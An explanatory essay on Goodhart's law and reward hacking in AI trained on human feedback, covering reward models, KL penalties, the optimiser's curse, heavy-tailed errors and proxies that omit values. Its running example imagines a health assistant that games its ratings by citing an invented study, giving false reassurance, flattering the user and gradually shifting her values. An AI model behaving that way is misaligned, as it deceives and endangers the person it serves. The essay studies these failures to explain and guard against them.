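# Goodhart's law and the hacking of human values in AI trained on human feedback

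## What is an objective built from human feedback, and what is Goodhart's law?

Developers want chatbots and other AI systems to be useful and honest, but nobody can write usefulness or honesty as a formula for a computer to maximise. So developers ask people to judge a system's outputs, and train it to produce more of what those people judge to be good. The true objective is what the people concerned actually value, which the training process never observes directly. The system instead learns to raise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a proxy becomes less trustworthy once somebody starts optimising for it. The law comes from economics, where the original problem arose because people changed their behaviour in response to a policy.

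### A footnote about money

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money British people and firms would hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that his 1970 results pointed to quite a stable relationship. The Bank used them as one argument for ending the direct controls on bank lending that had been in place, more or less continuously, since 1939. The reasoning was that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone instead of the controls.

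The controls ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of its publication. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart mainly blamed a change in the banks, which were newly free to compete and offered much better rates on deposits, so the level of deposits no longer indicated what it had before. The equation for narrow money kept working. He noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

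He turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote, in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the usual wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more famous version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) and took the idea from Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember and also broader, since it covers any measure, while Goodhart had in mind a relationship between economic quantities. Later writers have extended it to several distinct mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four.

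*What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example in which the number of births in a country rises and falls with the number of wedding rings sold about a year earlier. A government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. The correlation was real, but it held only while nobody interfered with the supply of rings.

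### From a rater's choice to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn human judgements into something a machine can optimise. For example, a health chatbot might have its users rate its answers. Anna has high blood pressure, feels fine, and asks whether she can stop taking her tablets. In answer A, the chatbot explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms and advises her to keep taking the tablets until she has talked to her doctor. In answer B, it tells her that she knows her own body best and that a break will probably do no harm.

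*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. First, developers take a language model that has learnt to continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers questions. Next, they ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, and use these choices to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it produces a single score for each answer. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce answers that score highly.

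The link between choices and numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent, that a rater will pick A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Training compares these predictions with people's actual choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

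The calculation doesn't include raters' reasons for their choices. If one rater picks answer A because it is medically sound and another picks it because it is longer, both choices change the scores in the same direction. When users give stars or a thumbs-up instead of comparing two answers, a reward model can learn to predict the rating directly, but it has the same limitation.

Optimisation comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. This changes the language model's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers, perhaps 16, without changing the policy, and shows the user only the one with the highest score.

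Developers who use reinforcement learning usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy gave Anna answers A and B equally often and the new one always gives B, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

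The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises movement away from the starting model, which matters a great deal when the reward model is wrong. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores B one point above A. With β at 1, training raises B's share from 50 per cent to 73 per cent. With β at 0.2, it raises B's share to more than 99 per cent. The penalty restrains mistakes and improvements equally, because it depends only on how far the policy moves from the starting model.

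Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone after a model's initial training. According to Lambert, they also train models on worked examples and use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Others replace the human rater with an AI judge, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, makes the target a compression of another model's approximation of what people value. Neither change gives the training process direct access to the true objective.

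### Four links between values and the score

Four steps connect what Anna cares about to the number that the assistant maximises, and each step can introduce a different kind of error.

| Link | In the health assistant | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Anna wants to stay well and to know the truth about her condition | Instability: values can be vague, conflict with one another or drift |
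| Judgement | She reads an answer and thinks it good or bad | Misjudgement: she cannot check the medicine |
| Feedback | She taps a thumbs-up | Loss: the tap leaves out her reasons and how strongly she feels |
| Reward model | It predicts her tap as a number | Misprediction: the answer is unlike those it learnt from |

Engineers tend to worry most about the last row, which is also the easiest to measure. The first row is a stranger problem. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning grew up around problems with a fixed reward, such as using as little energy as possible, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount. Human preferences, by contrast, change with experience. They may not fit on one scale at all. Some economists hold that people also have preferences about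 their own preferences, which makes any measurement depend heavily on context.

Feedback also loses information because developers usually pool the choices of many paid raters into one reward model. If half of the raters want bluntness and half want tact, the resulting score may suit neither group. Wang and colleagues describe the whole process as lossy compression, in which different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a fabricated proof can score as high as a valid one.

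Errors in one step also carry over to the next. A reward model that predicted Anna's taps perfectly would reproduce all her misjudgements, and a developer who checked only how accurately it predicted her taps would not notice them.

### Three ways to raise the score without serving the person

Suppose training has raised the health assistant's average score. Anna may be getting better answers, but the score could also have risen in three ways without her answers improving.

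The assistant may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Raters often approve of neat formatting and an authoritative tone, so the reward model has learnt to give higher scores for both. When the assistant puts a muddled reply about blood pressure under tidy headings, the score rises, but Anna finds the reply useless. In this case her rating shows the error, and developers can use fresh ratings of such answers to repair the reward model.

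The assistant may instead be fooling Anna. It cites an invented study to tell her that people who feel well can safely stop taking their tablets. She is relieved and gives the answer the top rating. The reward model correctly predicted that rating, so a more accurate reward model would not help, and might do harm by fitting more closely to what Anna falls for. To catch the problem, developers need evidence other than her rating, such as a doctor's review, a blood-pressure reading, or Anna's opinion once she has learnt the facts.

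Or the assistant may be changing what Anna values. At first she cares a good deal about being active at eighty, so she puts up with the tablets. Over months of conversation, the assistant keeps praising a life free of medical fuss, and she comes to care less about her later years. She now rates the easygoing answers highly. She knows the risks, and she would not change her ratings if a doctor went through them with her. Her ratings are correct by her present values, but the assistant has served her badly by the values she started with. Learning more about blood pressure would not settle which values to use. We shouldn't assume the older ones always take priority, since people also change their values for good reasons and sometimes on good advice.

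The line between deceiving someone and changing her values is blurry in practice. If the assistant convinces Anna that the tablets are poisoning her, she will want to stop taking them, but that wish rests on a false belief and should disappear when she stops believing it. A long conversation could easily both deceive her and change her values. The assistant can do this without planning to. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, so a policy can drift towards flattery or pressure if such answers earned high ratings.

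### Reward hacking and the Goodhart pattern

Researchers call the general failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective, even if training never finds that pair.

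Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, whose owner cares about all three equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, the proxy is no longer hackable. The kitchen still earns nothing, but cleaning one room can no longer score more than cleaning two. So a proxy can leave something out and still be safe, though it is hard to tell in advance which omissions are harmless.

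Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. An assistant that alters its user's values does something similar, with the user in place of the sensor.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where optimizing a proxy first improves the true objective and then, past some threshold, makes it worse. The paper compares this to exams, where marks usually go with knowledge of the subject, but a student under enough pressure to do well may start to cheat, and then the marks rise without the knowledge. Reward hacking is a broader term because it doesn't require the first phase, in which the true objective improves. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting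 power-ups instead of following the track, which would count as reward hacking even if the boat had never raced well during training.

The health assistant could plausibly go through both phases. Early training on ratings teaches it to answer the question Anna asked and to explain the medical terms, which helps her. When those improvements run out, the easiest way left to raise its score may be to reassure her. Her health then suffers while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation, and a developer who watches only the score cannot tell when it began.

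## Why does choosing the highest score also choose the errors in it?

A score can be right on average and still be too high for the option that ranks first. Bidders at auctions faced this problem long before language models existed.

### The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse

Thaler (1988) suggested a classroom demonstration in which an economics teacher fills a jar with coins, counts them, and auctions the jar to the class. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, because people are cautious, but the winning bid will be above it, and the teacher keeps the difference. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described this "winner's curse" in 1971. When several companies bid on the same oil field, the winner is usually one that overestimated its value, even if the companies' estimates are right on average. According to *I Won the Auction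 but Don't Want the Prize*, the curse gets worse with more bidders and more uncertainty about the value.

One person comparing several options faces the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of each option and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. If a reward model were used to pick the highest-scoring of ten equally good answers, the winning score would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error, on average.

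*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative when the estimates are unbiased. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because C was chosen, and its true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. C's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so C's must average zero or more.

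The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, it is 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If a reward model overrates every answer about blood pressure by the same amount, the ranking of the answers to Anna's question stays the same.

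*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. In Smith and Winkler's simple cases, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but that stops being true when some estimates are much noisier than others.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that an outcome can have a high proxy value because it is good or because the proxy overstates how good it is. A system that searches only for high proxy values will find both kinds, even if it isn't trying to cheat and the proxy is unbiased on average.

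An example on Arbital has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will belong to a losing action about nine times in ten, so someone who always picks the highest estimate will lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random. A similar problem plausibly affects reward models, since their scores should be least reliable for answers unlike any they were trained on.

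A stronger optimiser makes this worse because it searches more possibilities and can find smaller flaws. Reinforcement learning searches by moving a policy step by step towards higher scores, without having to list the possibilities one by one. If the reward model scores some kinds of output too highly, the policy will tend to move towards them.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating high estimates with suspicion. The decision maker starts with a prior expectation for each option and adjusts it only as far as the new estimate's reliability justifies. In Arbital's example, this would discount nearly all of a $100 estimate for one of the losing actions. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the necessary probabilities. Another concern, raised on Arbital, is that a wide enough search would also find mistakes in the prior.

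According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. In a counterexample it cites from Scott Garrabrant, the proxy and the true objective follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. Choosing the highest proxy value is then the best strategy available, and it will probably find something very good. Whether optimisation does harm depends on how the proxy and the true objective diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

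### Regressional: noise in the score

The regressional variant is closest to the optimiser's curse. The proxy equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. Anna might tap the thumbs-up because she is in a good mood, or tap the wrong button. With limited data, the reward model will learn some of these errors and overrate some answers.

Let X be an answer's true value, Z the noise and P = X + Z the proxy, and measure each from its own average. Suppose X and Z are normal and independent. Split X into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder:

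X = bP + R

Choose b so that R has no correlation with P. That requires b to equal the covariance of X and P divided by the variance of P. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is just Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). For jointly normal variables, having no correlation means being independent, so R averages zero whatever the proxy value is. This leaves

expected X, given proxy value p = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

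If true value has a standard deviation of 2 and noise a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 4 and 1, so true value accounts for 0.8 of the variance in scores. An answer that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be 4 points better than average, and one that scores 10 points above is expected to be 8 points better. The overestimate doubles from 1 point to 2, but the answer is also much better. In best-of-n sampling, going from 4 answers to 10 raises the winner's average score from 2.30 to 3.44 and its average true value from 1.84 to 2.75.

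The fraction is positive whenever true value varies, so expected true value always rises with the proxy, though an individual pick can turn out badly. Even if the noise had a hundred times the variance of the signal, each extra point of proxy would add about 0.01 points of true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula as a test. In their experiments the stand-in for true value eventually fell, so either the noise didn't meet the formula's assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

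Both assumptions matter. Arbital's ten actions violate the independence assumption, because the worst actions have the noisiest estimates. Extreme errors can also be more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimisation can then be counterproductive.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. When the formula holds, a developer can multiply every score by the fraction to get an unbiased forecast. The same answer still ranks first, because the correction shrinks every score by the same proportion.

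A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy is as good a guide at the top of the range as anywhere else. The objection seems right if the law means that the true objective eventually gets worse. The variant is still useful to know about, because a developer who takes the rising score at face value will overestimate how much the system has improved.

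### Extremal: the top of the range is different

In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between the proxy and the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the link can then fail. The learnt relationship may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the original range, as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve. The relationship itself may also change, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it and the readings come out too low.

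Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because longer answers were always better in its training data. Past some point, extra length stops helping, but the score continues to rise. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. They expected this variant to explain most of the fall in their own measurements. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

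The economist Joshua Gans gives a small example in which a useful proxy becomes harmful. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a model with three possible responses to a prompt. In the health assistant, they might be these:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague advice | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
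| False reassurance | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature that earned approval in the preference data. The third response scores far higher than the others on that feature. Across the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, so a developer who tested the reward model on a typical sample would probably be satisfied.

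Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to follow what happens as optimisation increases. The system picks the false reassurance whenever it appears among the n answers. It picks the vague advice only if all n answers are vague, and otherwise it picks the sound advice. The chance that no false reassurance appears is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that every answer is vague is 0.49ⁿ. So

expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

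| Answers drawn (n) | Average proxy | Average true quality | Chance of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |

At first, drawing more answers helps the system avoid vague advice. Quality peaks at n = 4, when the system has gained most of that benefit. After that, further draws mainly make the false reassurance more likely to appear. By n = 19, Anna would do slightly better with an answer picked at random, even though the average proxy score rises throughout.

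Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same rise and fall. Average quality is 0.85 when the penalty weight β is 0.02 and 0.55 when β is 0.005. Gans shows that it approaches 0.4 as the penalty vanishes, because the policy ends up giving the false reassurance every time.

The sound advice has nearly the highest proxy score, and the harm comes from a single response that scores 0.02 higher. This example best fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, although the model could already produce the bad response before training. A developer would probably find it by sampling a few hundred answers and asking a doctor to check the highest-scoring ones. An answer with a starting probability of one in a billion would be much harder to find before training made it common.

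### Causal: raising the score by another route

The causal variant occurs when somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, without affecting the true objective. Gao and colleagues again use answer length as their example. Suppose informative answers are longer and better, but length itself doesn't improve an answer. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy learns to pad its answers without making them better. In their extremal example, extra length helped up to a point, but here even the first padded sentence is useless.

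If the system raises its score only by selecting from answers it would have written anyway, the long ones will tend to be informative. Once training has taught it to pad, length is no longer much of a clue to how informative an answer is. Gao and colleagues expected this causal variant of Goodhart's law to behave much like the regressional one in their experiments, so a developer probably couldn't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

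Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which someone sets the measure directly, such as a teacher who changes pupils' marks. A health assistant could similarly get more thumbs-ups by asking for one at the end of every answer, without changing its advice. This can happen even when everyone understands the situation. In another of their examples, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, but the windmills change the wind enough to make the model wrong.

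### Adversarial: somebody else has a stake in the score

The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. Suppose a company that sells herbal remedies opens hundreds of accounts and gives top ratings to every answer that recommends its products. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the developer's training then makes the AI recommend the products more often. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the developer's measure contains the true goal plus some other factor, and the outside agent links its own goal to that factor, so it gains more as the developer selects harder on the measure.

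Incentives can also create the conflict. In a possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. Similarly, a rater whose pay depends on how many comparisons they complete has a reason to click through them without reading the answers.

Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" differently, for cases where the policy itself manipulates the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

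### Where does acting on the rater belong?

Suppose the health assistant fools Anna with an invented study. This looks like the causal variant, because the assistant has influenced her beliefs, which lie between what she values and the rating she gives. It may also be adversarial by Gao and colleagues' definition. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an agent with different goals, but training on ratings can produce such falsehoods in an assistant without them. Anna could get the same answers either way, so the answers wouldn't show which variant applies.

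The classification also depends on who is considered to be in charge. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher who changes marks as a causal case if the teacher sets the policy, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent working under someone else's policy. An AI system in training could fit either description, because it carries out the developer's optimisation but might also have learnt aims the developer didn't intend. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the adversarial category for being too broad and for being defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically. The post tentatively classes a system as adversarial if it deceives the person it works for because deception is easier than doing the job.

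The causal description is probably more useful in practice, because a developer can look for the route by which the assistant raised its score without first deciding whether the assistant has goals. But an assistant that did have goals might look for another route when one is blocked, so the adversarial question matters for judging whether a repair will last.

The taxonomy fits less well when the assistant changes what Anna values. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the true goal as a fixed function that assigns a value to every state of the world, and a Goodhart effect is a breakdown in the relationship between that function and the measure. If Anna has come to care less about her later years, the change is a causal Goodhart effect when judged by her original values, but no Goodhart effect at all when judged by her new ones.

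Defining the goal as whatever Anna valued before she met the assistant would settle the classification, but only by counting every later change of mind as an error.

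## When does further optimisation do harm instead of merely failing to help?

A developer who keeps optimising a flawed score may improve the answers, waste effort, or make the answers worse. Several mathematical papers since 2020 examine which outcome to expect. A lot depends on how often the score is wildly wrong and whether those errors tend to favour bad answers.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

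El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the options whose proxy score is above some cut-off, as the cut-off rises. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among these options falls to about zero, and strong if it turns negative, so that a higher score indicates a worse option. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also look at the average true value of the selected options, and add a benign category:

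| Outcome | True value as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, although the score becomes uninformative among the top options |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

Further optimisation does no harm in the regressional case if the noise is normal and independent. The 2024 and 2025 papers define "strong" differently. If true value rises, peaks and then falls back to average, Goodhart's law is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

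### Why the tail of the error decides

Suppose half of the health assistant's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The score adds an error that has nothing to do with quality. An answer that scores s is either a good one with an error of s − 1 or a bad one with an error of s. If f(x) is the relative frequency of errors of size x, then

odds that the answer is good = f(s − 1) / f(s)

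The table shows the resulting chance of a good answer for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The exponential errors become 2.7 times rarer with each extra point of size. The power-law errors, which are always at least 1 here, become only eight times rarer when the size doubles.

| Score | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 89% |
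| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly good. But an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99 under the power law, so we can infer almost nothing about quality from a score of 100. The power law is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

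In the power-law column, optimisation past a score of 2 does harm, but it only undoes the earlier gains. The share of good answers never drops below the 50 per cent that a random pick would give. The same limit applies whenever a developer accepts any answer above a minimum score and errors are independent of quality. A better answer is then at least as likely as a worse one to exceed the minimum, so the accepted answers can't be worse on average than random ones.

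El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a developer should be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and best-of-16 sampling, which keeps roughly the top 6 per cent, would require about 0.998.

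### When the errors depend on quality

A reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. For example, an answer that promises a miracle cure is both unusually bad and unusually likely to get an inflated score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has its thickest tail where true value is lowest. Selecting for a high score then drives the average true value towards minus infinity.

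Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence in more detail. If true value and error are jointly normal, and true value has the larger variance, the outcome stays benign. Dependence changes only how much true value each extra point of score brings, which is

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

where X is true value, Z is the error and c is their covariance. With variances of 4 and 1, independence gives 0.8, as in the earlier example. A covariance of 1 lowers this to 0.71. A covariance of −1 raises it to 1, because the score then understates good answers and only a very good one can score highly.

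The condition on the variances matters. If the variances are 1 and 4 instead, with a covariance of −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A developer would probably notice this early, since the score would be negatively correlated with true value from the start.

Heavy tails can produce a worse result. In another case from the same paper, true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors occur with the smallest true values. If errors are always at least 1, and those of size x have a frequency proportional to 1/x³, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the frequency is proportional to 1/x⁴, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001. In this construction a huge error is likely only when true value is tiny, and with a lighter tail the true value must be even smaller. The example is contrived, but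 it shows that a developer can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

### A very high score close to the starting policy

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, where they hope the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, because policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward within any KL limit above zero.

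The proof constructs such a policy by taking the outputs that score above some very high threshold t and raising their combined probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, because the policy scores at least t points with probability 10/t. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

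| Threshold t | New probability | KL cost if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL cost if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can earn the same extra reward with less and less KL divergence from its starting point, by producing more absurd outputs more rarely. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence required stays close to 10. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the starting policy. The developer would see an enormous reward but almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than not optimising at all.

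But they also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but training might not find it. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, and true value could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once the reward is large, the policy could raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse. Capping the reward would prevent this, but it can also do harm. For example, a share-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

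### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret and included one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

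Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. That is far less reward for the divergence than the exploits in the theorem achieve.

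These results are reassuring about one mechanism in two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better method might find higher scores. The tests also measured the whole reward, because nobody can observe the error separately, so light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Gao and colleagues measured a fall in their stand-in for true value, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of quality, though OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

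They give an example of how errors that depend on true value can limit the gains from optimisation even when the errors are light-tailed. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then requires either an answer ten standard deviations better than average or a mediocre answer with an error of about 9, which is much more likely. Nearly all of the highest scores therefore go to mediocre answers, and average true value never rises more than about one standard deviation above its starting point. For average true value to fall, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the errors would have to favour worse answers than these.

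### A score that leaves something out

A score with no random error can still be dangerous if it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, where a machine maximises a proxy based on only some of those attributes. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. As it does so, overall value rises at first and then falls.

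Every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level if this process settles. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy score, so the score could not yet have been at its maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is their sum, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them by

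2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and a machine maximises happiness alone. It reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to 4.25, so the total falls to 4.25. If beauty could fall as low as −10, the machine would take it there, even though happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32 and the total would fall to about −5.7. The proxy measures happiness correctly, but the machine will give up any amount of beauty for a small gain in happiness because beauty counts for nothing in its objective.

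The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises the last step. Under a technical condition called compactness, true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth makes two objections to the theorem. First, the omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. If the world starts with only 2 units of each good and neither can fall below zero, maximising happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although a proxy can still do harm when such a limit exists.

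Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than when they started. The world with 3 of each good meets this condition, but the world with 2 of each doesn't. I find this version more useful because a developer can check it against a real case. For example, if the health assistant's score ignored medical accuracy, no amount of politeness could plausibly make up for losing all of it. The result still covers only the end point of optimisation, so it doesn't show how soon the harm would begin.

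### Fragility of value

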